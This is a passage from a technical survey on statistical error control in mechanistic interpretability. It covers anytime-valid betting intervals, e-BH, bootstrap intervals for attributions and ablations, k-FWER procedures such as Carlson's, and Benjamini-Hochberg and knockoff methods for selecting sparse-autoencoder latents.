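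A second construction uses betting and adapts to the variance of the scores. For each possible mean m, an imaginary bettor starts with capital 1. After each score B, the capital is multiplied by 1 + λ(B − m), where the stake λ depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true mean, the bettor cannot expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval contains every m for which the capital is still below 20.

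Asiaee tested Hoeffding and betting intervals on circuits in GPT-2 Small, sets of attention heads that supposedly perform a task. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Recovery was the share of the original behaviour that returned when activations from the original prompt were patched into a corrupted one. After 2,000 prompts, the Hoeffding intervals extended about 0.070 on either side and the betting intervals about 0.005. For a circuit of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 prompts to establish an average recovery of at least 0.90, and the Hoeffding method needed 1,875. In a separate check with 500 runs per setting, including some that checked the interval after every 10 samples, coverage never fell below the nominal level.

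Asiaee's method also lets a researcher sample more heavily from interventions that have caused failures, and reweights the scores so that the target stays the same. In the main comparison, establishing a borderline result took a median of 3,800 samples with this sampling and 1,217 without it.

The guarantee requires independent prompts, a score with known limits and a target that does not change during the experiment. Asiaee's recovery score counts negative recovery as zero, so a component whose patch randomly moves the output up and down has a positive average score. For example, if its unclipped recovery is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the average score is 0.04. With enough prompts, a search would report a positive effect for a component that has none on average. A search should therefore use a score that can also be negative, rescaled to the required range.

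Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction when there are many candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the bettor's capital must reach 200,000 instead of 20, and the Hoeffding half-width at 500 prompts rises from 0.129 to 0.161. Asiaee names false discovery rate control as the next step.

Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, takes that step for latents by giving each one an e-process, a running measure of evidence that behaves like the bettor's capital. The e-process is computed from pairs of runs with and without the latent. Its value at any stopping time is an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The e-BH procedure then finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least p/(αk), and reports those k latents. This controls the FDR however the latents depend on each other.

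With 89 candidates and α = 0.05, a single discovery needs an e-value of 1,780, the same as under Bonferroni, but six discoveries need an e-value of only 297 each. Khera's procedure found six latents among 89 candidates on the same kind of sentence completion in GPT-2 Small, and five of the six have published descriptions that fit the task. Knockoffs, which Enkhbayar used, found none on the same data. In a synthetic task with known answers, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs.

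That record suggests the method is stricter than it needs to be. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 20 independent outcomes, three of which had real effects. Two versions of e-BH found an average of 0.4 and 0.6 real effects, while Bonferroni found about 1.3. A researcher who will analyse a fixed set of 500 labelled texts once has no reason to accept this loss of power. It is worth accepting when prompts keep coming and the researcher wants to stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

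Researchers who can stop a test at any time still cannot add candidates retrospectively. If they think of a new latent or fit a new direction after 300 prompts, its capital has to start at 1 and be updated only on the prompts that follow. The final correction also has to account for added candidates, for instance by reserving part of the 5% for them at the start.

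## Intervals for attributions and ablation effects

An attribution estimates how much editing a latent would change the model's output. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the attribution exactly for a given prompt, so it is not obvious what a confidence interval for it would mean.

### What is random when the model is fixed

Suppose a researcher zeroes a latent while the model completes one sentence, and the log-probability of the answer rises by 0.14. Running the model again gives the same number. The measurement involves no sampling, so it has no sampling error and no population interval.

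An interval makes sense when the prompts are a random sample from a larger population and the researcher wants the average over that population. The researcher must specify that population. Guo and colleagues divide their prompts into strata by task, answer and length in tokens, and define every quantity within a stratum. Without this division, their probes would mostly have measured differences between answers and lengths, which made up 63 to 82% of the pooled probe coefficient for the median latent, depending on the model.

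Some attribution methods add randomness of their own. For example, the Shapley value of an attention head is the change in the output when the head is switched on, averaged over all orders of switching on the heads. Researchers estimate it from a random sample of orders. They can therefore compute an interval for the Shapley value on one prompt, but it reflects only the error from sampling orders. Its width shrinks toward zero as they sample more orders, and it gives no information about other prompts.

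If each of n prompts gets its own m random orders, the variance of the average over prompts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{orders}}}{m}\Big).$$

A bootstrap over prompts captures both parts, because each prompt's number already includes its own random error. For a fixed total number of orders, nm, the variance is smallest when m = 1, so running one order on each of many prompts is better than running many orders on a few.

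### Attributions as averages

Let Δ_ij be the change that the edit of latent j makes to the activations on prompt i, and let F be the output. The gradient attribution and the ablation effect on that prompt are

$$a_{ij}=\Delta_{ij}\cdot\nabla F(h_i), \qquad D_{ij}=F(h_i+\Delta_{ij})-F(h_i),$$

where h_i is the vector of unedited activations. The estimate for latent j is the mean of a_ij or D_ij over prompts, and the centred contribution is the prompt's value minus that mean. The multiplier bootstrap for per-candidate effects then applies unchanged, with one multiplier per prompt, or per template if prompts share one. Like those effects, it needs no sparsity. A researcher who keeps adding prompts until the result is clear needs a confidence sequence instead.

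Unlike gradient attributions, ablations need a separate run for each latent on each prompt, or 5 million runs for 10,000 latents and 500 prompts. The researcher can skip prompts on which a latent never fires, since zeroing it there changes nothing. If latents fire on 1% of prompts on average, 50,000 runs remain.

Gradient attribution is only a first-order approximation to the ablation effect, and more prompts do not reduce the approximation error, so an interval for the mean attribution is not a valid interval for the mean ablation effect. When Guo and colleagues ablated single latents, the within-task correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 and 0.57 for two Gemma 2 models. A reasonable compromise is to shortlist latents with gradients and then ablate them on new prompts.

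Attributions often need no human labels, because the output of interest comes from the model itself, so the number of prompts can be far larger than 500. With 50,000 prompts, the simultaneous intervals for 10,000 latents extend only 0.02 standard deviations of the per-prompt attribution on either side of the estimate. Many of these intervals will exclude zero even though the effects are too small to matter. It is better to choose the smallest effect of interest in advance and report only latents whose whole interval lies beyond it.

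### Estimates that are only approximately averages

Many published scores are not averages but ratios or other functions of averages. Their error has the form

$$\hat\theta_j-\theta_j=\frac1n\sum_i\psi_{ij}+R_j ,$$

and the bootstrap reproduces only the sum. As for correlations, √n times the largest remainder |R_j| has to be small compared with 0.33 for 10,000 candidates, if the contributions ψ_ij have variance 1. A remainder that is harmless for a typical candidate can therefore still be too large for the worst one.

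For a ratio of two averages, the remainder is roughly the main error multiplied by the relative error of the denominator. If the denominator's standard deviation over prompts equals its mean, its relative error with 500 prompts is typically 4.5%. If all candidates share the denominator, as when the researcher divides by the total effect of the task, the remainder is then about 0.2 standard errors even for a candidate at the critical value of 4.56. If each candidate has its own independent denominator, the largest remainder among 10,000 candidates is about 0.36 standard errors. If each of those denominators is the firing rate of a latent that fires on 2% of prompts, the relative error is 31% and the largest remainder is about 2.5 standard errors.

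A ratio is zero only when its numerator is zero, so a researcher who wants a list of non-zero effects can avoid the problem by testing the numerator, which is an exact average.

Dividing within each prompt before averaging also gives an exact average, but it can produce extreme values. Patching scores often divide by the difference between the outputs on the original and corrupted prompts. If that difference is close to zero on some prompts, their scores are very large, and the population average may not exist.

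Averaging many biased estimates, each computed from a few prompts, leaves another kind of remainder. Dividing by n makes a covariance computed from three prompts a third too small on average, and averaging over more strata does not remove this bias. In a simulation by Guo and colleagues with 60 strata of three to five prompts each, nominal 95% intervals around such plug-in estimates covered the truth in 35 to 56% of datasets, while intervals around unbiased estimates covered it in 96 to 97%.

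Monte Carlo Shapley values are exact averages if every prompt gets fresh random orders. If all prompts share the same orders, part of the error remains however many prompts there are. For example, if 500 prompts share 100 orders, and the orders vary as much as the prompts do, this shared error is typically √(500/100) ≈ 2.2 standard errors. A bootstrap over prompts cannot measure it. The same problem arises when an ablation replaces activations with a mean estimated from a few texts. Guo and colleagues solve this by computing the mean on separate prompts and treating it as part of the ablation's definition.

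### Prompts with very large gradients

The gradient on a prompt multiplies the edits of all latents, so one prompt with a gradient 100 times the usual size can dominate the attributions of every latent that fires on it. One such prompt in the sample will mostly hide real effects, as a single extreme document does.

The problem is worse if the sample contains none of the rare prompts with huge gradients. Suppose these make up one prompt in 500 and account for much of the average effect. A sample of 500 prompts will include none of them 37% of the time. The intervals will then be narrow and centred on the wrong values for many latents at once.

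Suvorikova and colleagues simulated a similar problem in which influential documents made up 0.5% of the population. Their 95% simultaneous intervals covered all the true values in the following shares of samples.

| Documents in the sample | Simultaneous coverage |
|---|---|
| 64 | 27.5% |
| 256 | 72.0% |
| 1,024 | 92.5% |
| 4,096 | 93.5% |

At the smallest size, 145 of the 200 samples contained no influential document, and the intervals failed in all 145. A bootstrap cannot correct this because it can only resample documents already in the sample.

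A simple check for each latent is the effective number of prompts, (Σψ²)²/Σψ⁴, where ψ is a prompt's contribution. It equals n if all contributions have the same size and is close to 1 if one prompt dominates. It can reveal influential prompts in the sample, but not influential prompts that the sample lacks.

Measuring ablation effects in probabilities rather than log-probabilities limits their tails, because an ablation can change a probability by at most 1 but a log-probability by any amount. It also changes the quantity being estimated, so that a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 now counts for much less than a rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

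### Why an association does not determine an effect

Guo and colleagues prove that scores based on activations and outputs alone generally do not identify the effect of an edit. On natural prompts, activations vary only in some directions. Suppose we add a linear term to the output function that is zero on the observed activations and slopes in a direction perpendicular to all their variation. The output on every prompt stays the same, and so do all correlations, test statistics and probe coefficients. But depending on the slope we choose, an edit with a component in that direction can have an effect of any size and either sign.

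A steering edit adds a fixed multiple of the latent's direction. In their data, typically more than 99.9% of the edit's length lay outside the observed variation. This is partly because the samples were small. No stratum had more than 11 prompts, so the activations in each could vary in at most ten dimensions, and the full population may vary in many more. The proof also doesn't apply to someone who uses the model's weights, since they can compute the gradient directly.

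To compare associations and effects on the same scale, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe that predicts the output from a latent's direction and use its coefficient to predict the result of an edit. The prediction minus the true attribution equals a Stein residual plus an omitted-variable term minus an edit-gradient covariance. Each row of the next table gives an example in which only one of these three terms is non-zero.

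| Term | Cause | Example | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The output is a curved function of the activation, so the slope between prompts differs from the average local slope | Output x³; x is −1 or 1; the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term | The activation varies together with others that the edit leaves alone | Two activations are always equal; the output is the second; the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
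| Edit-gradient covariance | The edit is larger on prompts where the output is more sensitive | Output x²/4; x is 0 or 2; the edit sets x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The second row resembles latents A and B from the opening example, which fire together although the later layers respond only to A. In the last row, the actual ablation effect is −0.5, so the probe happens to be right and the attribution is twice as large as it should be, so gradient attributions also need to be checked against real ablations.

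### The size of the gap in four models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one autoencoder per model. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer in eleven tasks, including naming capitals, adding numbers and giving antonyms. Within each task, they selected latents at a target FDR of 5%, using an importance score that accounts for correlation between latents.

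The median attribution was 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Noise in the coefficients does not explain this gap, because the median would have been about 7 to 23% if the two quantities had been equal apart from sampling error. In a separate test on 380 latent-task pairs with large coefficients, small steering edits always changed the output in the direction the attribution predicted. The coefficients were about 130 to 400 times too large.

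For ablations of single latents, gradient predictions had the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases and probe predictions in 17 to 35%. The probe scored low partly because it reads only the last token. It therefore predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Probes on activations averaged over all tokens mostly avoid this problem, but they still overestimated the attribution by a factor of about 3 to 18 and had the wrong sign in 16 to 54% of cases.

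When the steering edit was five times the latent's largest observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half its size for 65 to 74% of the selected latents.

Controlling the error rate for associations therefore doesn't ensure that the selected latents have much effect. Of the 756 combinations of latent and task that passed the FDR procedure and had enough data, 208 (28%) had an ablation attribution of at most 0.001 standard deviations of the log-probability. These latents may well be associated with the output, so they aren't necessarily false discoveries, but ablating them one at a time would do little to change the model's behaviour.

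Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten latents per task by several criteria and ablated them on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger average effects than sets chosen by the difference in class means in 24 of the 28, but this difference was not significant after correction for the five comparisons. The test somewhat favours attributions, because they approximate the outcome it measures.

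A search for latents to steer or ablate should either use attributions from the start, or shortlist latents by association and then compute intervals for the effect of the intended edit on new prompts.

Guo and colleagues also simulated the coverage of their own intervals, using the stratum sizes of the real tasks and sparse activations like those of an autoencoder. Nominal 95% intervals covered the average ablation attribution in about 94% of datasets, but covered the Stein residual in only 82.0 to 83.5%, because sparse activations give its estimates heavy tails. For tasks with nine strata or fewer, coverage fell to between 78 and 80%. The intervals are therefore more reliable for the attributions than for the Stein residual, which is one of the explanations of the gap. Each interval covers one quantity, and simultaneous coverage could be worse.

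### Matching latents between autoencoders

Autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different latents, so a latent reported in one dictionary may not have a counterpart in another. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to look for counterparts. They give each latent a mass proportional to its average squared activation, then move the mass of one dictionary onto the other, favoring moves between latents that fire together and adding a penalty that spreads the mass out somewhat. In one small model, 98.75% of the mass of a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad" went to a single latent in the other dictionary. This made up only 55% of the second latent's mass, so the second latent also represented something else.

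The estimated fractions are smooth functions of averages over documents, so their error is an average of document contributions plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of documents. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two bootstraps give valid simultaneous intervals in large samples. One resamples whole documents and recomputes the matching each time. The other computes the contributions from derivatives and multiplies each document's contributions by a single normal random number. Both were tested in a simulation without rare documents, with three latents in one dictionary and four in the other. The nominal 95% intervals covered all four quantities of interest in 94.5 to 95.5% of samples with resampling and 95.0 to 96.5% with multipliers.

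The theory assumes that the dictionary sizes and the number of reported quantities are fixed, so it does not bound the remainder in the larger experiments, which used up to 6,144 latents and 768 documents per topic. Suvorikova and colleagues also derive a finite-sample bound, but it was uninformative at every sample size they tested.

The intervals also treat the trained autoencoders as fixed. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared the average matching cost on two topics, the standard error from retraining five autoencoders was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from sampling documents. An interval for a claim about autoencoders in general needs to include both sources of error.

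This inference covers similarity between activations or directions, but not between effects on the output. If the later layers are linear, two latents' effects cannot be more similar than their activations, so latents that rarely fire together cannot have similar effects across texts. Latents that always fire together may still have very different effects.

### Bootstrap sets of concepts for a neuron

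Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the bootstrap to assess which concept best describes a neuron. They start with a fixed list of concepts and a score for how well each concept's presence in an image matches the neuron's activation. They resample the images 100 times and find the best-matching concept each time. They then collect the concepts that matched best most often, until those concepts account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. They applied this method to neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier.

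The set is supposed to contain the concept with the highest true similarity to one neuron, if that concept is on the list and its similarity exceeds all the others by some margin. The claimed guarantee does not extend to many neurons jointly or to the neuron's effect on the output.

The threshold of 95 runs does not give 95% coverage either. Suppose 1,000 concepts match a neuron almost equally well and have similar sampling errors. Each is then about equally likely to enter the set, which can hold at most 95 of them, so the set contains the best concept in at most about 9.5% of datasets. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent trials, but they all resample the same images. If the wrong concept happens to score higher on the original images, it will score higher in most runs too. The sets are therefore better used to measure how much a neuron's label depends on the choice of images.

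Even sets with true 95% coverage would miss the best concept for about 500 of 10,000 neurons. A joint guarantee has to cover every pair of neuron and concept. With 1,000 concepts, there are 10 million pairs, and the Bonferroni critical value is about 5.85. For each neuron, the researcher can then keep every concept that the simultaneous intervals do not rule out as the best.

Yan and colleagues prove a different guarantee that does not use the bootstrap and extends easily to many neurons. When a concept's score is the share of images on which it agrees with the neuron, 500 images and 1,000 concepts give 95% confidence that the chosen concept's true score is within 0.21 of the best. Applying the same argument to 10,000 neurons jointly widens this to 0.28. Neither figure is very useful for a neuron that is active on 5% of images, because a concept that appears in no image already agrees with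 it on 95% of them.

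## Allowing a limited number of false discoveries

A familywise guarantee limits the probability of even one false report, however many latents are on the list. That standard is right when much depends on a single latent, such as one that someone will build a monitor on, but it is too strict when the search is only the first stage of a study. If a researcher plans to ablate every reported latent on new prompts anyway, a few false reports add only a few ablations, whereas nobody will re-examine a real latent that the first stage missed.

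### What a weaker guarantee buys

Suppose 100 of 10,000 independent latents have a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the others have none, and each class has 250 texts. The next table compares five procedures. The first three keep the chance of k or more false reports at 5%, and the last two, which are explained below, keep the false discovery rate at or below 10%.

| Procedure | Critical value | Real latents found, of 100 | False reports, on average | Chance of any report if no latent is real |
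|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWER (k = 1) | 4.56 | 11 | 0.05 | 5% |
| k-FWER, k = 5 | 3.72 | 36 | 2 | 86% |
| k-FWER, k = 10 | 3.46 | 46 | 5 | over 99% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 3.48 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, corrected for any dependence | 4.29 | 18 | 0.2 | 1% |

Tolerating up to four false reports (k = 5) more than triples the number of real latents found. Getting intervals as narrow with k = 1 as with k = 5 would take about 50% more texts.

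The last column shows that when no latent is related to the label, the procedure with k = 5 still reports at least one in 86% of datasets. A list of three latents from this procedure is therefore no evidence that any latent is related to the label, but a list of thirty is strong evidence that most of them are.

The limit on the number of false reports also applies to any subset of the list. If at most four of forty latents are false, at most four of the ten easiest to describe are false, so at least six of those ten are real. FDR control gives no such limit for a subset.

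Much of the gain disappears when latents overlap. If the 10,000 latents came in 2,000 groups of five exact copies, a false report for one latent would also mean false reports for its four copies, and the critical value for k = 5 would be 4.21 instead of 3.72. A simple extension of Bonferroni tests each candidate at level kα/p. The expected number of false reports is then at most kα, so the chance of k or more is at most α. This method allows for the worst-case dependence, so it uses 4.21 even for independent latents. Estimating the dependence therefore helps much more for k = 5 than for k = 1, where Bonferroni is almost exact for independent candidates.

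### Carlson's procedure

The most direct application of the high-dimensional bootstrap to autoencoder latents is in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025; substantially revised in November 2026).

1. Run every text through a language model and an autoencoder. For each latent, record 1 if it fires on any token of the text and 0 otherwise. Merge latents that have identical published descriptions. This gives about 10,000 indicators per text.
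2. Drop the latents that never fire in the sample.
3. State one hypothesis per latent, for example that a treatment has no effect on how often it fires. Compute each latent's estimated effect and t statistic.
4. Run the multiplier bootstrap with one random number per text, shared by all latents. In each draw, record the k-th largest absolute t statistic instead of the largest. The critical value c is the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
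5. Report every latent whose |t| exceeds c.
6. If there are at least k reports, optionally repeat the test on the remaining latents with a lower critical value.
7. Have a language model describe each reported latent from the ten texts on which it fires most strongly, and test the description on texts held out from the start.

Step 5 controls the k-FWER for the same reason that the maximum controls the FWER. It makes k or more false reports only if the k-th largest statistic among the unrelated latents exceeds c. The k-th largest over all latents is at least as large as the k-th largest over the unrelated ones, so c is at least as high as it needs to be.

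Step 6 follows two algorithms that Romano and Wolf published in 2007. It is more complicated than step-down testing for k = 1 because up to k − 1 of the earlier reports may be false, and nobody knows which. The first algorithm therefore adds k − 1 of the reported latents back to the remaining ones and computes the critical value. It repeats this for every possible choice of k − 1 reported latents and uses the highest critical value. With 162 reports and k = 5, there are about 28 million choices. The second algorithm adds back only the k − 1 reported latents with the smallest statistics. Carlson's proof that this is valid assumes that every real effect is large compared with B√(log p/n), which a researcher can't check. Carlson's pseudocode skips step 6, which loses little when the list is a small part of the dictionary.

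In the experiments, the effect is usually the treatment's coefficient in a regression of the indicator on the treatment and a few controls. Each latent has its own small regression, so the method doesn't need the sparsity that joint probe coefficients require.

The critical value from step 4 also gives an interval for each latent. With 95% confidence, fewer than k of these intervals miss their true values. In the example with 500 texts, the half-width for k = 5 is 0.33 standard deviations instead of 0.41. These intervals are less suitable for a single latent chosen after the search, since its interval may be one of the up to four that miss.

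### What the theorem requires

Carlson's theorem holds as the number of texts grows, under these conditions:

- The texts are independent.
- The contributions have tails no heavier than exponential, on a scale B, and fourth moments of at most a constant times B².
- Every latent's contributions have a variance above some fixed positive number.
- B²(log(pn))⁵/n shrinks to zero. For studentised statistics, B must also stay bounded.
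- k stays fixed as n and p grow.

Carlson calls the moment conditions mild. Yes-or-no indicators satisfy the tail condition, but the variance condition is harder to meet. An indicator with firing rate q has variance q(1 − q), so the theorem covers only latents whose firing rates are bounded away from zero. Studentising fixes the variance but makes B about 1/√q, so rare latents remain a problem.

Latents that never fire are easier to handle. The theorem covers only latents that vary in the population, and the researcher can drop those that don't vary in the sample. Their statistics would be zero, so dropping them doesn't change the k-th largest value as long as at least k of the other statistics are positive, which is practically certain with thousands of active latents.

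The requirement of a fixed k comes from the underlying limit theorem. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Multiplier Bootstrap Procedure for the kth Largest Coordinate of High-Dimensional Statistics*, prove that the error in the bootstrap's rejection probability is at most a constant times

$$k^2\left(\frac{B^2\log^5(pn)}{n}\right)^{1/4}.$$

This bound shrinks to zero only if k⁸B²(log(pn))⁵/n does. For k = 5, the factor k⁸ is 390,625, so keeping the bound as small as for k = 1 would take roughly 390,625 times as many texts. With 758 texts, 5,420 latents, B = 1 and a constant of 1, the bound is 5.7 for k = 1 and 143 for k = 5. Both values are uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

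This is an upper bound, and the actual error need not grow with k. A larger k lowers the critical value, which moves it closer to the centre of the distribution, where the normal approximation is usually better. In Carlson's simulations with placebo treatments, the only setting with too many false reports was k = 1 with 150 texts.

Newer theory does not yet remove the restriction for latents. A preprint by Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), *Gaussian Approximations for the kth coordinate of sums of random vectors*, lets k grow with the number of candidates but limits that number more tightly. Feng (2026), in *High Dimensional Bootstrap and Asymptotic Expansion for the k-th Largest Coordinate*, proves a much smaller error for fixed k, of order 1/n up to logarithms, when the multipliers have a third moment of 1. But the main result requires the largest correlation between candidates to be small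 compared with 1/(log p), which is 0.11 for 10,000 candidates, so near-duplicates violate this condition. The result also requires data with a continuous component, which yes-or-no indicators lack.

### Choosing k

Carlson recommends choosing k before seeing the results, based on the cost of following up false reports and the number of discoveries expected. A researcher can also fix a short grid such as 1, 5 and 10, report the list for the largest value, and mark each latent with the smallest k at which it appears. Each of the three limits then holds with 95% confidence, but all three together hold only with at least 85% confidence. The 85% guarantee also applies to a single limit chosen from the three after seeing the lists.

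To find out how large k can be, Carlson suggests assigning placebo treatments at random, so that every report is false, and running the procedure for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The error control appears to break down at the first k for which the number of reports is large relative to k. In one of the applications below, with 4,697 latents, this happened only above k = 1,700. The theory is thus far more pessimistic than this result, although a guarantee of at most 1,699 false reports would have no practical use.

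### Limiting the share of false reports

A limit on the number of false reports is hard to choose without knowing how long the list will be. A researcher may instead want 95% confidence that the false discovery proportion, the share of reports in the list at hand that are false, is at most γ, say 10%.

A bootstrap designed for this would have to let k grow with the length of the list, which the theory does not allow. Carlson instead extends an older method called augmentation. Suppose the k-FWER procedure reports R latents, and the researcher adds the q latents with the next largest statistics. In the worst case, all q are false. With 95% confidence, the share of false reports is then at most

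$$\frac{k-1+q}{R+q}.$$

The researcher adds as many latents as possible while keeping this at or below γ, which gives q = (γR − (k − 1))/(1 − γ), rounded down. If γR is less than k − 1, the researcher reports no latents.

For R = 162, k = 5 and γ = 10%, the formula allows 13 more latents, for a total of 175. For R = 17 with the same k and γ, it doesn't allow any to be reported, because four false latents would already be 24% of the list.

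A 95% guarantee that the share of false discoveries is at most 10% implies an FDR of at most 14.5%, because the share could be 100% in the remaining 5% of datasets. Compared with controlling the FDR at 10%, augmentation therefore gives a stronger guarantee about the list at hand but a weaker one about the average share across datasets.

### Three applications

Carlson reanalysed texts from three published studies, one of which contained two experiments. In each case, 10 to 20% of the texts were set aside for checking the descriptions. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the augmentation formula to Carlson's counts.

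| Experiment | Texts (n) | Active latents (p) | Discoveries, k = 1 | Discoveries, k = 5 | Longest list with at most 10% false, from k = 1 / from k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, after an expert's explanation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 | 117 / 175 |
| Inflation, after a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 | 3 / none |
| Reasons for opposing police defunding | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 | 5 / none |
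| Work emails with and without ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 | 51 / 137 |

In the first experiment, by Andre and colleagues, some households read an expert text that blamed inflation on pent-up demand after the pandemic. A day later they explained inflation in their own words. The original study had coded 16 themes by hand and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points. A latent for words such as "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rose by nearly the same amount. The original study also found fewer mentions of an energy crisis. No latent specific to energy fell, but several about the war in Ukraine or international actors did, so Carlson suggests that respondents turned away from global explanations in general. With k = 1, the Bonferroni correction yielded 97 latents and the bootstrap 106. Allowing four false reports added 56 more.

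In the second experiment, k = 1 was too strict. Respondents read either an article of their choice about inflation or one about tourist attractions in Miami. With k = 1, there were three discoveries, including a latent for the word "a" or "an" before "result". None of the three had a description that passed Carlson's accuracy threshold. With k = 5, there were 17 discoveries, including latents for supply and demand, consumer spending and labour shortages. At least 13 of the 17 should be real.

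In the third experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues asked respondents why a fictional person had joined a campaign against defunding the police. Some respondents learned that this person had first read an article supporting the campaign. All five discoveries with k = 1 concerned articles or sources. With k = 5, the discoveries also included latents for academic authority and for being persuaded. In a 2025 draft, Carlson had used a different autoencoder, with 12,005 active latents, on 1,033 answers to the same question and found 2 latents with k = 1 and 11 with k = 5. The general conclusion is the same, but the number of discoveries depends on the dictionary, and the error rate does not account for a choice between dictionaries.

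In the last experiment, by Noy and Zhang, managers and human-resources professionals wrote a company-wide email, some of them with ChatGPT. The 46 discoveries include three latents for the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". They need more caution than the discoveries in the other experiments, because the sample of 138 is smaller than any that Carlson simulated, and the simulations already found too many false reports for k = 1 at a sample size of 150. ChatGPT also probably changes the frequency of most latents at least slightly, so the hypothesis of exactly zero effect is not very interesting here, and the intervals are more informative than the number of discoveries.

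An analysis in Carlson's appendix shows this even more clearly. It tests whether each of 1,173 latents has a firing rate of zero in answers about the causes of inflation. A latent that fires once in the sample can't have a rate of zero, so all of these hypotheses are known to be false without testing. The 186 discoveries are the latents that fire in enough of the 428 answers to produce a large t statistic. Carlson notes that the estimated rates and their intervals are the real result, but intervals for rare latents are unreliable at this sample size.

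Carlson mostly presents latents whose descriptions classify held-out texts with over 75% accuracy. For a latent that fires in 10% of texts, a description that fits no text would be 90% accurate. Precision and recall would be better filters for rare latents. Carlson defines both but does not use them in the applications.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The standard way to control the FDR needs only a p-value for each candidate. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iα/p, and reports the first i candidates. Here α is the target FDR.

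If the researcher reports every candidate with a p-value below t, at most about pt false reports are expected. If R candidates pass, the estimated share of false ones is pt/R. The procedure uses the largest t that keeps this estimate within α. With 10,000 candidates and a target of 10%, a single discovery needs a p-value of 0.00001, but 50 discoveries need only 0.0005 each. The threshold is therefore looser when more latents are real, so the procedure finds more of them. It also depends less on the normal approximation than Bonferroni, which needs accurate p-values at 0.000005.

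The guarantee holds if the candidates are independent or satisfy a condition called positive regression dependence. Roughly, a higher statistic for an unrelated candidate must never make high statistics for the others less likely. Latents can violate this condition in a one-sided search for those that are more active on toxic texts. Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense latents that represent opposite directions of the same quantity, so when one is unusually active in the toxic texts, the other tends to be unusually inactive. Carlson rejects the procedure for this reason. A violation does not mean that the procedure fails badly in practice, and Carlson cites proofs that versions of it remain valid in large samples when dependence is weak.

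A correction by Benjamini and Yekutieli makes the procedure valid under any dependence. It divides the target rate by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/p, which is 9.8 for p = 10,000 candidates, so a target of 10% becomes about 1%. In the example at the start of this section, this reduces the number of real latents found from 45 to 18. The 5-FWER bootstrap finds 36 in that example and is also valid under any dependence, but only in large samples.

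Running the procedure separately on several tasks does not control the FDR of the combined list. Guo and colleagues apply it at 5% within each of their eleven tasks. If the tasks were independent and no latent were related to any of them, the procedure would report at least one latent in 43% of datasets, and every report would be false. Their real lists were long, so this extreme case does not describe their results. A researcher can control the FDR over all tasks by pooling the p-values before sorting them.

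### Intervals for the selected candidates

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives a list of selected candidates but no intervals, and ordinary 95% intervals for those candidates would miss the true values too often. Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a way to control the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true values. If the researcher selects R of p candidates, each selected candidate gets an ordinary interval with error probability Rα/p instead of α.

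If all p candidates had such intervals, about p × Rα/p = Rα of them would miss their true values. Even if all these misses fell among the R selected candidates, they would make up only a share α of the selected intervals. Because R is random, the full proof needs independence or a form of positive dependence, as the procedure itself does.

When 50 latents are selected from 10,000 at the 10% level, each interval has an error probability of 0.0005 and a critical value of 3.48. The half-width in the running example is 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 for simultaneous intervals. After Benjamini-Hochberg selection at the same level, every reported interval excludes zero, which is consistent with the selection.

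These intervals cannot support claims about the latents that were not selected. They also limit the error rate only on average over the whole list, so if the researcher then discusses the three most striking latents, all three intervals may miss the true values.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the FDR without p-values. For each latent, the researcher generates an artificial copy, the knockoff, that relates to the other latents exactly as the original does but has no connection to the label beyond what the originals explain. The researcher then fits one probe to all the originals and knockoffs together and computes

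$$W_j = |\hat\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| ,$$

where β̂_j is the weight of latent j and β̃_j the weight of its knockoff.

If a latent adds nothing about the label once the others are known, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W_j ≤ −t is therefore an estimate of how many false ones have W_j ≥ t. The version called knockoff+ reports every latent with W_j ≥ t, for the smallest t such that

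$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}} \le \alpha .$$

Because of the 1 in the numerator, a 10% target requires at least ten discoveries, and a 5% target requires at least twenty. This may explain why knockoffs found nothing in Khera's comparison, where the other method found six latents.

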